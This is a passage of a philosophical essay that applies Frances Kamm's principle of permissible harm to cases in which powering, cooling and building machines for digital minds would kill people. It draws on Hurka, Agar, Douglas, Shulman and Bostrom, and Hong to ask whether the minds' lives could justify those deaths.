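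But if energy use rose a hundredfold, the heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, close to the usual estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Twenty trillion digital minds using 100 watts each, as in the valley, would have this effect on their own. Clean energy wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, point out that fusion power would be carbon-free but would still warm the planet directly. Energy use would take about 230 years to rise a hundredfold at 2 per cent growth a year, but less than 50 at 10 per cent. Noticeable warming could come sooner. In Flanner's climate simulations, one scenario for 2100 warmed the surface by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees Celsius at the scale of continents, but neither current heat nor the amount he projected for 2040 produced significant warming at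 that scale.

Heat can matter locally much earlier. UCAR gives averages of 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, up to 40 per cent of the local effect of carbon dioxide. The valley's site would add 1 watt per square metre if its 100 megawatts spread evenly over 100 square kilometres, and 100 watts per square metre if they stayed within one. It would add about 0.0000002 watts per square metre to the global average. So if the site's heat kills ten people, they almost certainly live close to it, perhaps in streets where the cooling system discharges hot air during a heatwave. The operator could often save them by moving the outlet or the site, and he would have no excuse for not trying under any of the three theories of mind.

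## Harm from building and powering the machines

Before a digital mind can have its first experience, miners have to dig up copper and other metals, factories have to make chips, builders have to clear land, and the site has to be supplied with power and cooling. People may die at any of these stages. Functionalists and dualists disagree about whether a running processor is part of a mind's life, but neither would say that a copper mine is. Whatever happens before the machines start computing can cause the minds' good but can't be part of it. These earlier steps are therefore mere means, and Kamm's principle is strictest about harm caused by mere means.

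Suppose that waste from the mine poisons ten villagers. Under Kamm's principle, a million good digital lives cannot justify the poisoning, because it isn't caused by those lives or by any part of them. The villagers would still have died if the company had gone bankrupt before anyone built a processor, so that no digital mind ever lived. In Lazy Susan II, by contrast, the rocks fall only because the five have reached safety, so nobody would have died in the rockslide if the table had jammed.

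The deaths at the mine may be years in the past by the time the minds exist. An operator who buys second-hand processors doesn't cause the deaths that occurred when they were made, so the principle, which is about acts that cause harm, doesn't forbid him to run them. Ordering new processors is different if he knows that making them will kill people. The manufacturer's free choice to go ahead is a weaker excuse for him than the minds' later decision to expand is for their creator, because the manufacturer is only doing what he pays it to do.

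### Why Exhaust is forbidden

In Exhaust, the generators that power the site give off fumes that kill ten people. The operator brought the generators to the valley, and the fumes are poisonous in themselves, like the gas in Foot's hospital. If he knows the fumes will kill people, the principle forbids him to run the generators, no matter how many minds they supply and even though nobody wants the ten to die.

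A defender of the operator might point out that when the minds think harder, their processors draw more current and the generators burn more fuel. If the extra fumes are the only deadly ones, the minds' own lives seem to cause the deaths, much as the weight of the five people on the table causes the rockslide.

But suppose the pump in Foot's hospital speeds up whenever the recovering patients breathe more deeply, and the sixth patient dies only because of the extra gas. The staff would still be poisoning him with their equipment, and it would be strange if connecting the pump to the patients made this permissible. Kamm's permission is plausible when people's safety disturbs rocks that happen to be nearby, but much less plausible when their recovery drives a machine that somebody installed to produce it.

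Kamm also distinguishes between protecting people and protecting the things they need. In a case that Brand-Ballard takes from *Intricate Ethics*, a runaway trolley is about to destroy a tool needed to save many lives. Kamm thinks nobody may turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, although someone may do so if it is heading for the many people themselves.

If a flooded river in the valley were about to destroy the machines running the minds, diverting it towards ten homes would resemble turning the trolley, provided that running constitutes the minds' being alive. If the river were instead about to destroy the generators, it would threaten only a tool, and on Kamm's view diverting it towards the homes would be impermissible. Yet if nobody diverted the river, the minds would die in both cases, a little later if they lost the generators. Anyone who finds the verdict on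 the generators hard to believe also has reason to doubt the verdict on Exhaust, since both depend on treating a generator very differently from a processor.

### Harm through something that was already there

The principle forbids harm from a mere means "at least" when the means causes it directly. In her notes to the lectures, Kamm explains that harm is direct when the thing the agent introduces does the harm itself, and indirect when that thing does harm by affecting something that was in the surroundings independently. The complexity of the process doesn't matter, so if someone sets up a long series of levers and pulleys that ends by crushing a bystander, the harm is still direct.

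Kamm's main example is the harmless hospital gas that moves deadly germs towards a bystander. She thinks the staff may use it. She says more tentatively that a passer-by might also be permitted to send a second trolley into the first, if the second would hit nobody but would shake loose rocks that kill a bystander.

Two driving cases make the distinction more precise. Someone is driving five dying people to hospital and could take either of two roads. On the first, vibrations from the car will topple rocks at the roadside, which will kill a bystander. The second is made of loosely packed rocks, and the car will send some of them tumbling onto a bystander. Kamm thinks the driver may take the first road but not the second.

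Her definition doesn't fully explain this. The driver introduced neither set of rocks, so both were in the surroundings independently of him. Woollard reports a further condition, that the means must not overlap with the harm or its direct cause. The driver uses the loose rocks to get to the hospital, and those rocks kill the bystander. He doesn't use the rocks at the roadside. So what the agent uses seems to matter, as well as what he introduces.

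Dams make a good test of this. Suppose the valley's operator replaces his generators with a hydroelectric dam. In one version, the water rising behind the dam drowns ten people in their homes. In the other, nobody lives where the water rises, but the weight of the reservoir loosens a distant slope, which collapses and kills ten people. (In both versions the ten cannot be moved, and the operator knows that they will die.)

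The slope is like the rocks at the roadside, so Kamm's exception may allow the dam. But on the fuller test, the flood is direct harm and the principle forbids it, because the operator collects the water to drive his turbines, as the driver uses the loose rocks to reach the hospital. If the test were only about what the operator introduced, even drowning people under his own reservoir would be indirect harm, since he introduced only a wall, and the water was already in the river and would have flowed past harmlessly.

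The two aren't always separate in real dams. Filling the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy made a mountainside less stable, and in 1963 it slid into the water. The slide pushed a huge wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people. Nobody had planned on this, so nobody knowingly accepted the deaths for a greater good. The better account of the deaths is that the reservoir water killed the people, and that it was part of the means whatever set it moving. An engineer who had foreseen the disaster could have blamed the mountain instead.

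Harms at other stages of the chain need to be sorted in the same way. The examples in the table are invented, and the verdicts are inferred from Kamm's cases.

| Stage | What kills ten people | How the principle seems to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Poison from the mine's waste gets into their water | Direct harm, so forbidden |
| Chip making | The factory gives off a toxic gas | Direct harm, so forbidden |
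| Clearing land | A hillside slides after builders cut down the trees that held it in place | Indirect harm, if it is harming at all |
| Cooling | Bacteria multiply in the cooling towers, and mist carries them to nearby houses | Probably direct harm |

Clearing the hillside removes trees that were protecting the people below, rather than introducing a new threat, so on Woollard's account of removed barriers it matters who owned the trees. If they belonged to the people below, cutting them down does harm, though the exception for indirect harm might still permit it. If they belonged to the builders, cutting them down merely allows the slope to fall, and Kamm's principle doesn't apply.

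The cooling towers differ from Kamm's case of the hospital gas that moves germs, although the germs exist beforehand in both. The germs in Kamm's case were already deadly, whereas the bacteria that cause lung disease live naturally in fresh water, and a few in a river may harm nobody until warm water in a tower lets them multiply. The operator's equipment also sprays that water into the air as part of how it cools, so he uses the water that kills people, as he used the water in the reservoir.

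### Several companies, one chain

The exception faces a problem here that it doesn't face in Kamm's hospital cases, because one firm may dig the metal, another generate the power and a third run the machines. Suppose a company mining metal for digital minds leaves an unstable heap of waste above a village. Years later, a power company building a station for the same digital minds shakes the ground, and the heap slides onto the village. If the mining company had caused the tremor, its own waste would have killed the villagers, so the harm would clearly be direct. But the power company can say that the heap was there independently of anything it introduced.

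It would be absurd if dividing the work between two firms made the deaths permissible. Kamm's wording suggests a way to avoid this result, because she refers to what "we" introduce "in trying to save these people". If "we" includes everyone working to produce the same good, the heap isn't independent of the means, however many companies are involved. But this reading wouldn't cover waste from an unrelated mine that closed a century ago, and the villagers might reasonably ask why the heap's age and ownership should affect whether a company may bury them.

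They could put the same question to Kamm about the slope and the reservoir. In *Intricate Ethics*, she links the forbidden cases to subordination, meaning that the people harmed rank below the means that is useful to others. Woollard asks why that should be true when the means harms people directly but not when it harms them indirectly, and notes that Kamm isn't sure the idea can justify all the details. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, goes much further, calling the difference between collateral damage and directly attacking innocent people an illusion.

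The exception is most convincing in an emergency. The hospital staff have five dying patients, and any draught could have carried the germs to somebody. A company planning a dam has years to study the slope, and if it builds anyway, it knowingly starts a landslide. Many people who would accept the harmless gas would probably not accept the dam, which seems more wrong even though the example rules out other ways to get power. Kamm says only that indirect side effects are "possibly" an exception, so someone who otherwise accepts her principle could refuse to apply the exception here.

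### Exhaust in the open air

In Exhaust, fumes go straight from a chimney into people's lungs, but real exhaust behaves less simply. In 2024 and 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and people living nearby campaigned against the pollution. The turbines were not run for the sake of any digital mind's welfare, but the operator of a site that did host digital minds might use the same kind.

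Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs, and if it makes somebody fatally ill, the harm is direct. This is true even if most of the people it kills already had asthma or heart disease. A victim's weakness has to count as part of the victim, rather than as an independent thing in the surroundings like the germs. Otherwise almost any harm to a frail person would be indirect, including the harm that Foot's gas does to a hospital patient.

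Nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone, which damages lungs too, when they react in sunlight with vapours from traffic, paint and trees. The vapours were already in the air, so ozone looks more like indirect harm. But some of the ozone's oxygen comes from the nitrogen dioxide itself. Sunlight splits an oxygen atom from it, and that atom joins ordinary oxygen to make ozone. People therefore breathe in part of what the turbines released, whereas the harmless gas only pushes germs towards people. Under Woollard's condition, the means overlaps with the cause of the harm, so the exception doesn't apply.

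This gives the same verdict for both pollutants, but it does so by tracing a single atom. If the exhaust had only sped up a reaction among other gases, the ozone would have counted as indirect harm, and it is hard to see why the residents' protection should depend on that difference. A regulator applying Kamm's principle would do better to treat anything that predictably forms from the exhaust as part of the exhaust.

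Exhaust also differs from most actual pollution in that ten people will certainly die. A real operator usually exposes thousands of people to a small extra risk, and nobody may ever know which deaths the turbines caused. Kamm doesn't say in her lectures how to apply her principle to such risks. A ban on every tiny risk from a mere means would rule out nearly all power stations, whatever they supply. But if an operator can predict that about ten people will die over the years, not knowing who they will be doesn't exempt him from the principle.

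### Hurka's arms factory

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who commented on Kamm's lectures when they became a book, argues that Kamm draws the line between permitted and forbidden harms in the wrong place. In his example, as Metapsychology reports it, an air force fighting a just war has to bomb a munitions factory, and some civilians nearby will die. On Kamm's principle, the bombing is impermissible if pieces of the bomb kill them but permissible if pieces of the factory do. Hurka finds this very hard to accept. The same number of civilians die either way, and it seems not to matter whether the pieces that hit them came from the bomb or the factory.

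Suppose engineers have to blast a hillside to reach copper for the machines that run digital minds, and the explosion will kill ten people. Pieces of the explosive's casing would do direct harm, and so would pieces of ore, because the engineers are using the ore. But if the pieces that hit people are worthless rock from beside the ore, the harm may be indirect and the blast permissible. It is implausible that the type of rock that hits people could settle whether the engineers may go ahead.

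Kamm had in effect accepted Hurka's result years earlier. In two cases that Brand-Ballard also reports from *Intricate Ethics*, a bomber attacks a munitions factory next to a school. Kamm thinks he may bomb the factory if the vibrations will make the school's roof collapse on the children, but not if pieces of the bomb will fly into the school. Hurka's case therefore probably didn't surprise her, but it is evidence against the principle for people who don't share her judgment.

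Hurka also objects that the principle draws an arbitrary line in a sequence of means. The bomb destroys the factory, the destruction stops the supply of weapons, and this saves people the weapons would have killed. If what matters is their survival, the destruction of the factory is a means to it, just as the bomb is. The factory's fragments come from a later step than the bomb's, but it is unclear why that should make the harm permissible.

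Much of the chain that leads to the minds avoids this problem. The principle treats direct harm from a mine, a chip factory or a generator alike, so nobody has to decide which is closer to the good. The line falls where the machines start computing, which is a natural place for it if computing constitutes the minds' lives. Hurka's complaint is stronger there, because exhaust from a generator and waste heat from a processor could kill the same people and yet get different verdicts. If computing merely causes the minds' experiences, the line has to move again, to a point after everything physical.

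His remaining objection is that the principle relies on an ambiguity in "the greater good". In the factory example, the phrase could refer to the factory's destruction or to the survival of the people its weapons would have killed. Pieces of the factory come from the greater good if that good is the factory's destruction, but only from a means to it if the good is people's survival. The permission depends on the first reading, but only the second describes something important enough to justify killing civilians.

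A site operator could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose the cable that supplies the minds leaks current into a flooded street and electrocutes ten people. The operator might say that the greater good is the minds having power, which consists in the current flowing, so the good itself causes the harm. But power matters to the minds only because it lets them live, and if their living is the greater good, the current is a mere means and the principle forbids the harm. Anyone applying the principle must use the same description of the good when weighing it against the deaths as when asking what caused them. If the operator counts a million lives as the good that outweighs ten deaths, he must show that those lives, rather than the current, caused the deaths.

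### Kamm's answer, and what war might change

Kamm replied to Hurka in *The Trolley Problem Mysteries on Trial* (2016), where she discussed how her principle applies to conduct in war and how well it explains people's intuitions about trolley cases. Her lectures and other work on war suggest some answers to the particular charges.

One answer starts from Kamm's response to Tractor Case II, a correction that gives a special place to the removal of a threat. Hurka himself had raised with her the problem that the correction addresses. An arms factory threatens the people whom its weapons will kill. Its destruction constitutes their being free of that threat, while the bomb only brings the destruction about. This gives Kamm a reason to distinguish fragments of the factory from fragments of the bomb without claiming that a ruined factory is the greater good. It doesn't help the operator of a mine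 or a generator, because he is supplying something that minds need, not removing a threat to anyone.

Kamm could also say that the factory was there before the bombers came, whereas they brought the bomb with them. The Independent Intermediary Principle, which she has suggested but not adopted, would rely on this distinction. The distinction between what an agent brings and what he finds is at least less arbitrary than one between two steps in a sequence. But it would make the permission for Heat harder to defend, since the operator brings the processors as well as the generators.

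The other possible answer is that war is special. In *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), Kamm separates a general principle of permissible harm from further principles that apply only in war, and considers whether war might permit ways of killing that the general principle ordinarily forbids. If it does, she could agree with Hurka that the air force may bomb the factory even if bomb fragments kill the civilians, and still say that nobody may do something similar in peacetime. The valley is not at war, so this exception would not cover the operator.

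She also describes an attack in which a bombed factory sends deadly fumes into a neutral country. Although the general principle might allow this harm, she thinks it is normally wrong to choose that attack over one that kills civilians in the countries at war. She compares this to a prize fight, in which the boxers have to take the punches and the audience doesn't. As an illustration, she suggests that one neutral death might count as much as 300 deaths among the attacker's own civilians or 500 among the enemy's. So even for Kamm, how people die is not enough to show that killing them is permissible.

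However, treating war as special doesn't fully answer Hurka, because his example has a peacetime version. Suppose a bystander can save five people only by blowing up the trolley that is about to hit them, and a fragment will kill somebody standing nearby. If the fragment comes from the bomb, this is essentially Kamm's Bomb Case, and she thinks the bystander may not set it off. If it comes from the trolley, the principle seems to permit the explosion, because the trolley's being in pieces constitutes the five people's safety. That verdict is no easier to believe than the one on the factory, and it can't be explained away by appealing to war.

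Even if Hurka is right that the source of the fragments is irrelevant, Exhaust may not be permissible. His example tempts us to permit the bombing in both versions, but most people are sure that the hospital staff may not release the poisonous gas. Someone who thinks that Exhaust and Heat must be judged alike could just as well conclude that the operator may not run the processors either.

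## Which benefits can justify a human loss

Even when Kamm's principle seems to permit the way a harm comes about, the good meant to justify it may be of the wrong kind. Kamm concluded this by considering rescuers who can save some people only by giving up on others.

### Giving up one's own rescue

A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one man, or right, where it will block the path the bystander needs to take to save five other people. Nobody else can save those five, and he isn't responsible for the trouble they are in. Kamm thinks he should turn the trolley right, which arguably lets five people die but kills nobody.

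This seems inconsistent with her view of the ordinary trolley case. If the same five people had been on the track, he would have been allowed to turn the trolley onto the one man to save them. It is unclear why he may kill the man to save them from a trolley, but not to remain able to save them from something else.

Part of the answer may be that the trolley threatens only a path, not the five themselves. Kamm doesn't think this is the whole answer, because she makes the same judgment about a man who is keeping five people alive with his own life-support machine and can spare a stranger by letting the trolley wreck it. The five have no complaint if his optional help ends, but the stranger would have a complaint about being hit.

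In the ordinary trolley case, the five have a complaint about being hit, though not against the bystander, who has no duty to turn the trolley. Kamm requires a complaint of this kind for a benefit to count as the greater good.

A complaint doesn't require a wrongdoer. If a strong wind were driving the trolley, nobody would be treating the five unjustly, but Kamm wants to allow for turning it in that case too. She suggests in a note that people may have a complaint just because there is no "rightful treatment of them". By contrast, a man who stops providing optional life support may be treating the people who depend on it rightfully. Kamm calls her conclusion about these cases tentative. All the people in them already exist, so applying the condition to minds nobody has created goes well beyond her examples.

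### Minds facing deletion and minds nobody has made

Suppose the valley's million minds already exist and their machines are failing. An engineer can save them by starting a reserve set of machines, but heat from the reserve machines will kill ten people. The minds have a complaint about dying, like people in the path of a wind-driven trolley. If running the reserve machines constitutes the minds' being alive, the principle may permit the engineer to start the machines.

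Now suppose nobody has created the minds. The machines, the heat and the ten deaths are the same, and the million lives would be just as good. But if the engineer leaves the machines off, no minds will exist to complain. The argument against starting them goes as follows.

1. A greater good can justify harming someone only if somebody would have a complaint if that good did not come about.
2. If the engineer leaves the machines off, the minds never exist, and those who never exist have no complaints.
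3. Nobody else has a complaint about the minds' never existing.
4. So the minds' good lives cannot justify the ten deaths.

If this is right, the principle does not permit killing people for the sake of uncreated minds, so the ordinary constraint against killing applies. This holds whether or not functionalism is true and whether or not the heat comes from the good itself.

A case without computers supports the first step. A couple can have children only if they live in a particular house on an unstable hillside. They expect to have five children, whose footsteps they know will one day bring down rocks that kill a neighbour who cannot move away. As in Lazy Susan II, the weight of living people sets off the rocks. But many people who would turn the table to save five people from a trolley would not think five new lives could justify the neighbour's death.

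The second step applies only to minds that will never exist. If another company will create the minds next year whatever the engineer does, and his choice determines only whether they survive, they will exist and so can complain.

Someone could challenge the third step by pointing to living people who want the minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts demand for AIs that convincingly imitate dead relatives, and digital researchers might find cures for people who are now ill. A patient who dies for lack of a cure may well have a complaint. But if the greater good is the patient's recovery, running the minds is a mere means to it, and the principle forbids the heat as it forbids the hospital gas. The engineer can't appeal to the patients to show that somebody would have a complaint, then switch to the minds' lives to show that the greater good itself caused the harm.

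For existing minds, it matters what shutdown involves. If engineers save a mind's state and restart it a year later, it may lose only time, and preventing that loss would hardly justify ten deaths. Deletion is more like death, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete minds often and replace them with newer editions that earn more on the same hardware. They think a mind that dies young when it could have lived much longer might have an especially strong claim to resources. On Kamm's condition, a mind facing deletion has a complaint that its uncreated successor lacks, even if the successor would be happier.

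Copies are harder to classify. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might count as the same person running twice, rather than a new one. If so, it seems doubtful that a mind could complain about not being run a second time. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also describes a significant debate among philosophers about whether strong desires would be enough for strong welfare claims in minds with little or no conscious experience. The valley's minds are conscious by assumption, so their complaints don't depend on the answer.

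### Is a better world enough?

On an impersonal view of value, a world with more good lives is better, even if it is better for nobody in particular. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many such views, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. Creating a million minds would then certainly be a greater good.

However, Kamm doesn't think a greater good always justifies harm, so her condition is compatible with an impersonal view of value. Someone could believe that the valley would be better with the minds in it, spend a fortune to create them, and still refuse to kill ten people for the minds' sake.

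This makes the condition easier to defend than the person-affecting principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. They introduce the principle with Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, "not making happy people". If we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Kamm's condition avoids this consequence because it limits only what we may do to people for the sake of a good. It allows that we have reasons to pursue the good in other ways.

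The climate example still poses a problem. Suppose that diverting a river onto ten people would prevent a century of pollution, but would also change who is born during that century. If nobody diverts the river, a million people will live hard lives that are still worth living. Diverting it would not have made them better off, because they would never have existed. If a complaint requires somebody to be worse off, these people have none, and the cleaner century cannot count in favour of diverting the river. Kamm's broader sense of "complaint" may avoid this problem, since people who have to breathe polluted air may not be receiving rightful treatment even if they owe their existence to the pollution. But it does not give a complaint to minds that never exist, because they receive no treatment at all.

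Extinction is a harder test. In one hypothetical case, a cloud of gas is about to make everyone on Earth infertile, and a bystander can divert it only towards one man, whom it will kill. Living people could complain about losing the chance to have children. But for many people the worst part would be the loss of all later generations, who would never exist to complain. Anyone who thinks this loss could justify the man's death must either reject the first step of the argument or treat extinction as a catastrophe that overrides the constraint. Creating a million more minds in the valley would not prevent such a catastrophe.

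Under Kamm's condition, a mind's welfare can matter before the mind exists. If the engineer creates a mind that lives in misery, that mind will have a complaint. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which we ought to create enough happy beings to offset such suffering. But a happy mind that is never created has no complaint, and creating it wouldn't remove the miserable mind's complaint. So the need to offset suffering would not, on Kamm's condition, permit the engineer to kill anyone.

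### Agar on creating needy beings

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes a different argument that comes close to the complaint argument. He discusses "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, and supposes that they would treat people exactly as people deserve. They might still be entitled to use people in lethal medical experiments, as people use monkeys. The victims could not complain about the experiments, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to perform them. Agar thinks nobody is obliged to create post-persons, and that we avoid creating their needs by not creating them.

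The valley's minds have the same moral status as people, so they would not be entitled to experiment on anyone. But Agar's point about the earlier choice still applies. If an official shares out scarce power fairly and ten people die, their complaint may be against whoever created a million new claimants without securing enough power for them.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. As a safeguard, they suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A similar rule could require a creator in the valley to secure 100 watts for each mind before starting it. Otherwise he could create minds first and then appeal to their complaints to justify taking power from people.

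Agar also distinguishes supreme emergencies from supreme opportunities. Following McMahan, he thinks it can be right to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to save a town, but he thinks it is wrong to sacrifice people merely to bring others great benefits. Rescuing a million minds from deletion looks like an emergency, whereas creating a million minds looks like an opportunity. However, Agar's evidence is the strict limits on medical experiments, and medical research also saves lives. The limits may instead reflect a constraint against using people as means, which wouldn't settle a case like Heat.

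Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that Agar considers only how the new beings would affect those who remain ordinary people. The new lives might be good enough in themselves to outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a world with all the animals we have now but no people, where a godlike observer could create people but doing so would make the animals' lives worse. He says it is not at all clear that creating people would be wrong.

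If Douglas is right about this case, beings who don't yet exist can sometimes provide a good that justifies harm. But many people think that constraints protect animals less than they protect people. Suppose the observer could instead create a million people on an island, but doing so would kill the ten who already live there. It is much harder to believe that he may do this. Douglas gives a good reason to think that new lives have value, but a weaker reason to think that we may kill people to create them.

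He also points out that existing people could become post-persons themselves, and the change would then benefit somebody. In a similar digital case, doctors could save a dying woman by transferring her mind to a computer, if she would still be the same person afterwards. Because she already exists, she would have a complaint about dying, and her digital life would count as a good that could justify harm.

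In *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), Ingmar Persson argues that Agar's case is biased in favour of ordinary people. Kamm's condition doesn't have that bias, because uncreated children have no more of a complaint than uncreated digital minds. It does favour whoever exists first. If digital minds already lived in the valley and no people did, the minds could refuse to die for the sake of future human children.

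### Minds that live on a gift of power

Existing minds may also lack a complaint, depending on who supplies their power. Suppose the people of the valley own the power station and run the million minds out of generosity. A power surge is about to kill twenty people in their homes. The valley's engineer can send it to the minds' site, where it will cut off their supply for good, or to a distant farm, where it will kill ten people who have never depended on the valley. If Kamm is right about the life-support machine, the engineer should cut off the minds, even though all million will die, because they would lose only what the valley was giving them.

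This reasoning depends on who redirects the surge. A stranger provides the minds with nothing, so he couldn't claim to be merely ending his own help. The minds would have a complaint if he sent the surge to them, and he might have to send it to the farm instead. The same threat to the same individuals could therefore call for opposite choices from the engineer and the stranger.

It is also doubtful that supplying the power is optional. Kamm sets aside the view that someone who has begun to help people is committed to them, and in her case of the blocked path, the rescuer isn't responsible for the trouble the five are in. People who create digital minds, however, are responsible for the minds' need for power, much as parents are responsible for their child's need for food. A mother can't treat feeding her child as a favour she may stop whenever she likes. If creators owe their minds power,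 the minds have a complaint when the power stops. Some ways of getting that power would still be wrong, just as it would be wrong for the mother to kill a neighbour for his food.

Without a limit like this, Kamm's condition would reward creators for keeping minds dependent. A company could pay its minds nothing, bar them from owning anything, and call their electricity a gift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the question of whether to give digital people legal rights to wages and property. A mind that buys its own power with its wages doesn't depend on anyone else for life support.

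The same reasoning could count against people. In the future that Shulman and Bostrom describe, digital minds make the world vastly richer. If people come to live on power that the minds generate and choose to share, people will be the ones on life support. A digital engineer who must redirect a power surge might then have to cut off the people's power rather than kill a smaller number of independent minds. Much would depend on whether people had a right to their share or received it only as a gift.

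### Many small gains

Kamm's principle also requires the good to be greater than the harm, so applying it means deciding how benefits to different minds add up. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research, distinguishes two ways digital minds might outweigh people. A single mind might gain more from a given resource than any person could. Or the minds might gain more together because there are so many of them, even if each gains no more than a person would. The post criticises Shulman and Bostrom for treating large numbers as evidence that individual minds are super-beneficiaries.

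Most experts seem to expect that any outweighing would come from many minds together, at least at first. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked experts to look ten years beyond the creation of the first digital mind and estimate what share of digital minds' total welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. These forecasts are weak evidence, because nobody has yet observed a digital mind.

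The difference between individual and collective gains shows up in the valley if engineers can pause the minds. The homes are short of 5 megawatts. Engineers could free that power by deleting 50,000 minds or by pausing every mind for 72 minutes a day. The total loss of running time is the same, but deletion would end 50,000 lives, while pausing would take no more than 72 minutes a day from any mind. Minds that don't age might lose even less, because a pause would only postpone part of their lives.

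Many people who think we should save the greater number of lives refuse to add up small losses in the same way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, no matter how many people are watching. Kamm has argued similarly that the chance to cure somebody's sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people we save from death. On views like these, saving 50,000 minds from deletion might outweigh ten deaths, but sparing a million minds a daily pause would not.

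*Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) offers a different way to stop large numbers of digital minds from crowding out humanity, while still judging acts only by the welfare they produce. Hong argues that most such theories imply that it is better to replace one happy human with ten digital minds that each have a hundred times his welfare. If every such replacement improves the world, the best world contains no humans. To avoid this, Hong gives additional welfare less weight when it goes to a group that already has a lot. If W<sub>m</sub> is the minds' total welfare and W<sub>h</sub> is humanity's, the overall good is g(W<sub>m</sub>) + g(W<sub>h</sub>), where g rises more and more slowly, as a square root does.

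Suppose the valley has 950,000 minds and 10,000 people, each life counts as one unit of welfare, and g is the square root. Giving all the homes' power to the minds would support another 100,000 of them. The minds' contribution to the overall good would rise from about 975 to 1,025, but the people's contribution would fall from 100 to zero, so replacing humanity would make things worse. Giving the minds only 5 megawatts of that power would kill ten people, but it would raise the minds' contribution by about 25 and lower the people's by only 0.05. Hong's theory therefore protects humanity as a group without protecting these ten people. Protecting them would require something like Kamm's constraint.

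### Counting only the extra good

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

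The Arb Research post says the 90 per cent figure is poorly explained. Presumably the idea is that extra resources do people little good once everyone is very well off. The compromise also requires enormous growth, because an economy would have to become 10,000 times larger before 0.01 per cent of it equalled everything humans have today. In the valley, 0.01 per cent of the power is 10.5 kilowatts, enough for ten people. The valley would need about 100 gigawatts before 0.01 per cent could support all 10,000 people.

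The compromise also helps us work out how much good a harm would bring about. If digital minds already have 99.99 per cent of the resources, someone who takes the rest can't justify the resulting human deaths by pointing to every digital life, because nearly all those lives would continue anyway. He can count only the extra good that the last 0.01 per cent makes possible. Similarly, a surgeon who has already saved a thousand patients this year can't add them to the five she would save by killing a healthy man.

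In the valley, the ten deaths in Shortage make room for only 50,000 of the million digital lives, because the other minds don't need the homes' power. The number would be smaller still if officials could identify the ten people at risk and give each the missing half kilowatt. That would take only 5 kilowatts, enough for 50 minds. Anyone who assumes that the minds' good outweighs ten deaths would then have to defend that assumption for 50 minds.

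A total utilitarian would still take the human share, because fifty minds are more than ten people and the last 0.01 per cent of a vast economy might support more minds than humans. On Kamm's view, it also matters who would receive the extra resources. If they would be used to create new minds, nobody would have a complaint if those minds were never created. If all the existing minds would share them, each would gain only about a hundredth of one per cent, and many people would not accept that such small gains add up to outweigh a death. Taking the human share is easier to justify if existing minds would otherwise die and would have a real complaint about that, but even then the principle would have to permit the way in which the humans died.

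## Why the causal route might matter to the person harmed

Someone who dies of generator fumes in Exhaust loses exactly what he would have lost in Heat, where hot air from the processors kills him. His family's grief and the minds' gain are also the same. So if Heat is permissible and Exhaust isn't, the reason can't be that he fares worse in Exhaust. Kamm accepts that her principle needs a deeper justification, and she looks for it in the status that people have.

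### Inviolability

On Woollard's account of *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm thinks a right mainly reflects the worth of the person who has it, rather than mainly serving to protect his interests. A person can therefore have a right against one kind of treatment and no right against another, even if both would kill him. Kamm calls this status inviolability. People are more inviolable the more things others may not do to them, even for a good end.

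Inviolability depends on what others are permitted to do to a person, not on what they actually do. A murderer who kills five people wrongs them but does not lower their moral status. If it were permissible to kill a sixth person to stop him, it would also be permissible to kill any of the five in a similar situation. All six would then have a lower status, although more of them would survive.

This helps with an old puzzle about side constraints. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, why is it wrong to kill one to prevent five such killings? Suppose a rival firm is about to scan a hundred unwilling people, and the valley's engineers can prevent this only by scanning ten. Someone who only wanted to minimise scannings would tell them to go ahead. Kamm can answer that if scanning the ten were permissible, the hundred would lose status too, since they have no protection that the ten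 lack. Woollard thinks this part of the argument succeeds. It shows that a constraint can rest on the victim's status without requiring anyone to minimise violations.

Woollard doubts the more ambitious claim that a constraint against killing gives people a higher status than a duty to save the greatest number would. People might instead have a high status because others may not leave them to die. She expresses this idea in a principle she calls "Save", which forbids killing people or letting them die unless avoiding this would require too great a sacrifice from the agent, or at least as many people of equal status would otherwise die.

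Kamm objects that, under this kind of principle, someone who is saved because he belongs to a larger group owes this to the group's size and not to anything about himself. Woollard replies that Save protects every person as an individual. Kamm's own constraint also takes account of numbers, since someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. Save makes it easier to justify sacrificing people but harder to justify abandoning them, and Woollard sees nothing in the idea of inviolability to show that this gives them a lower status.

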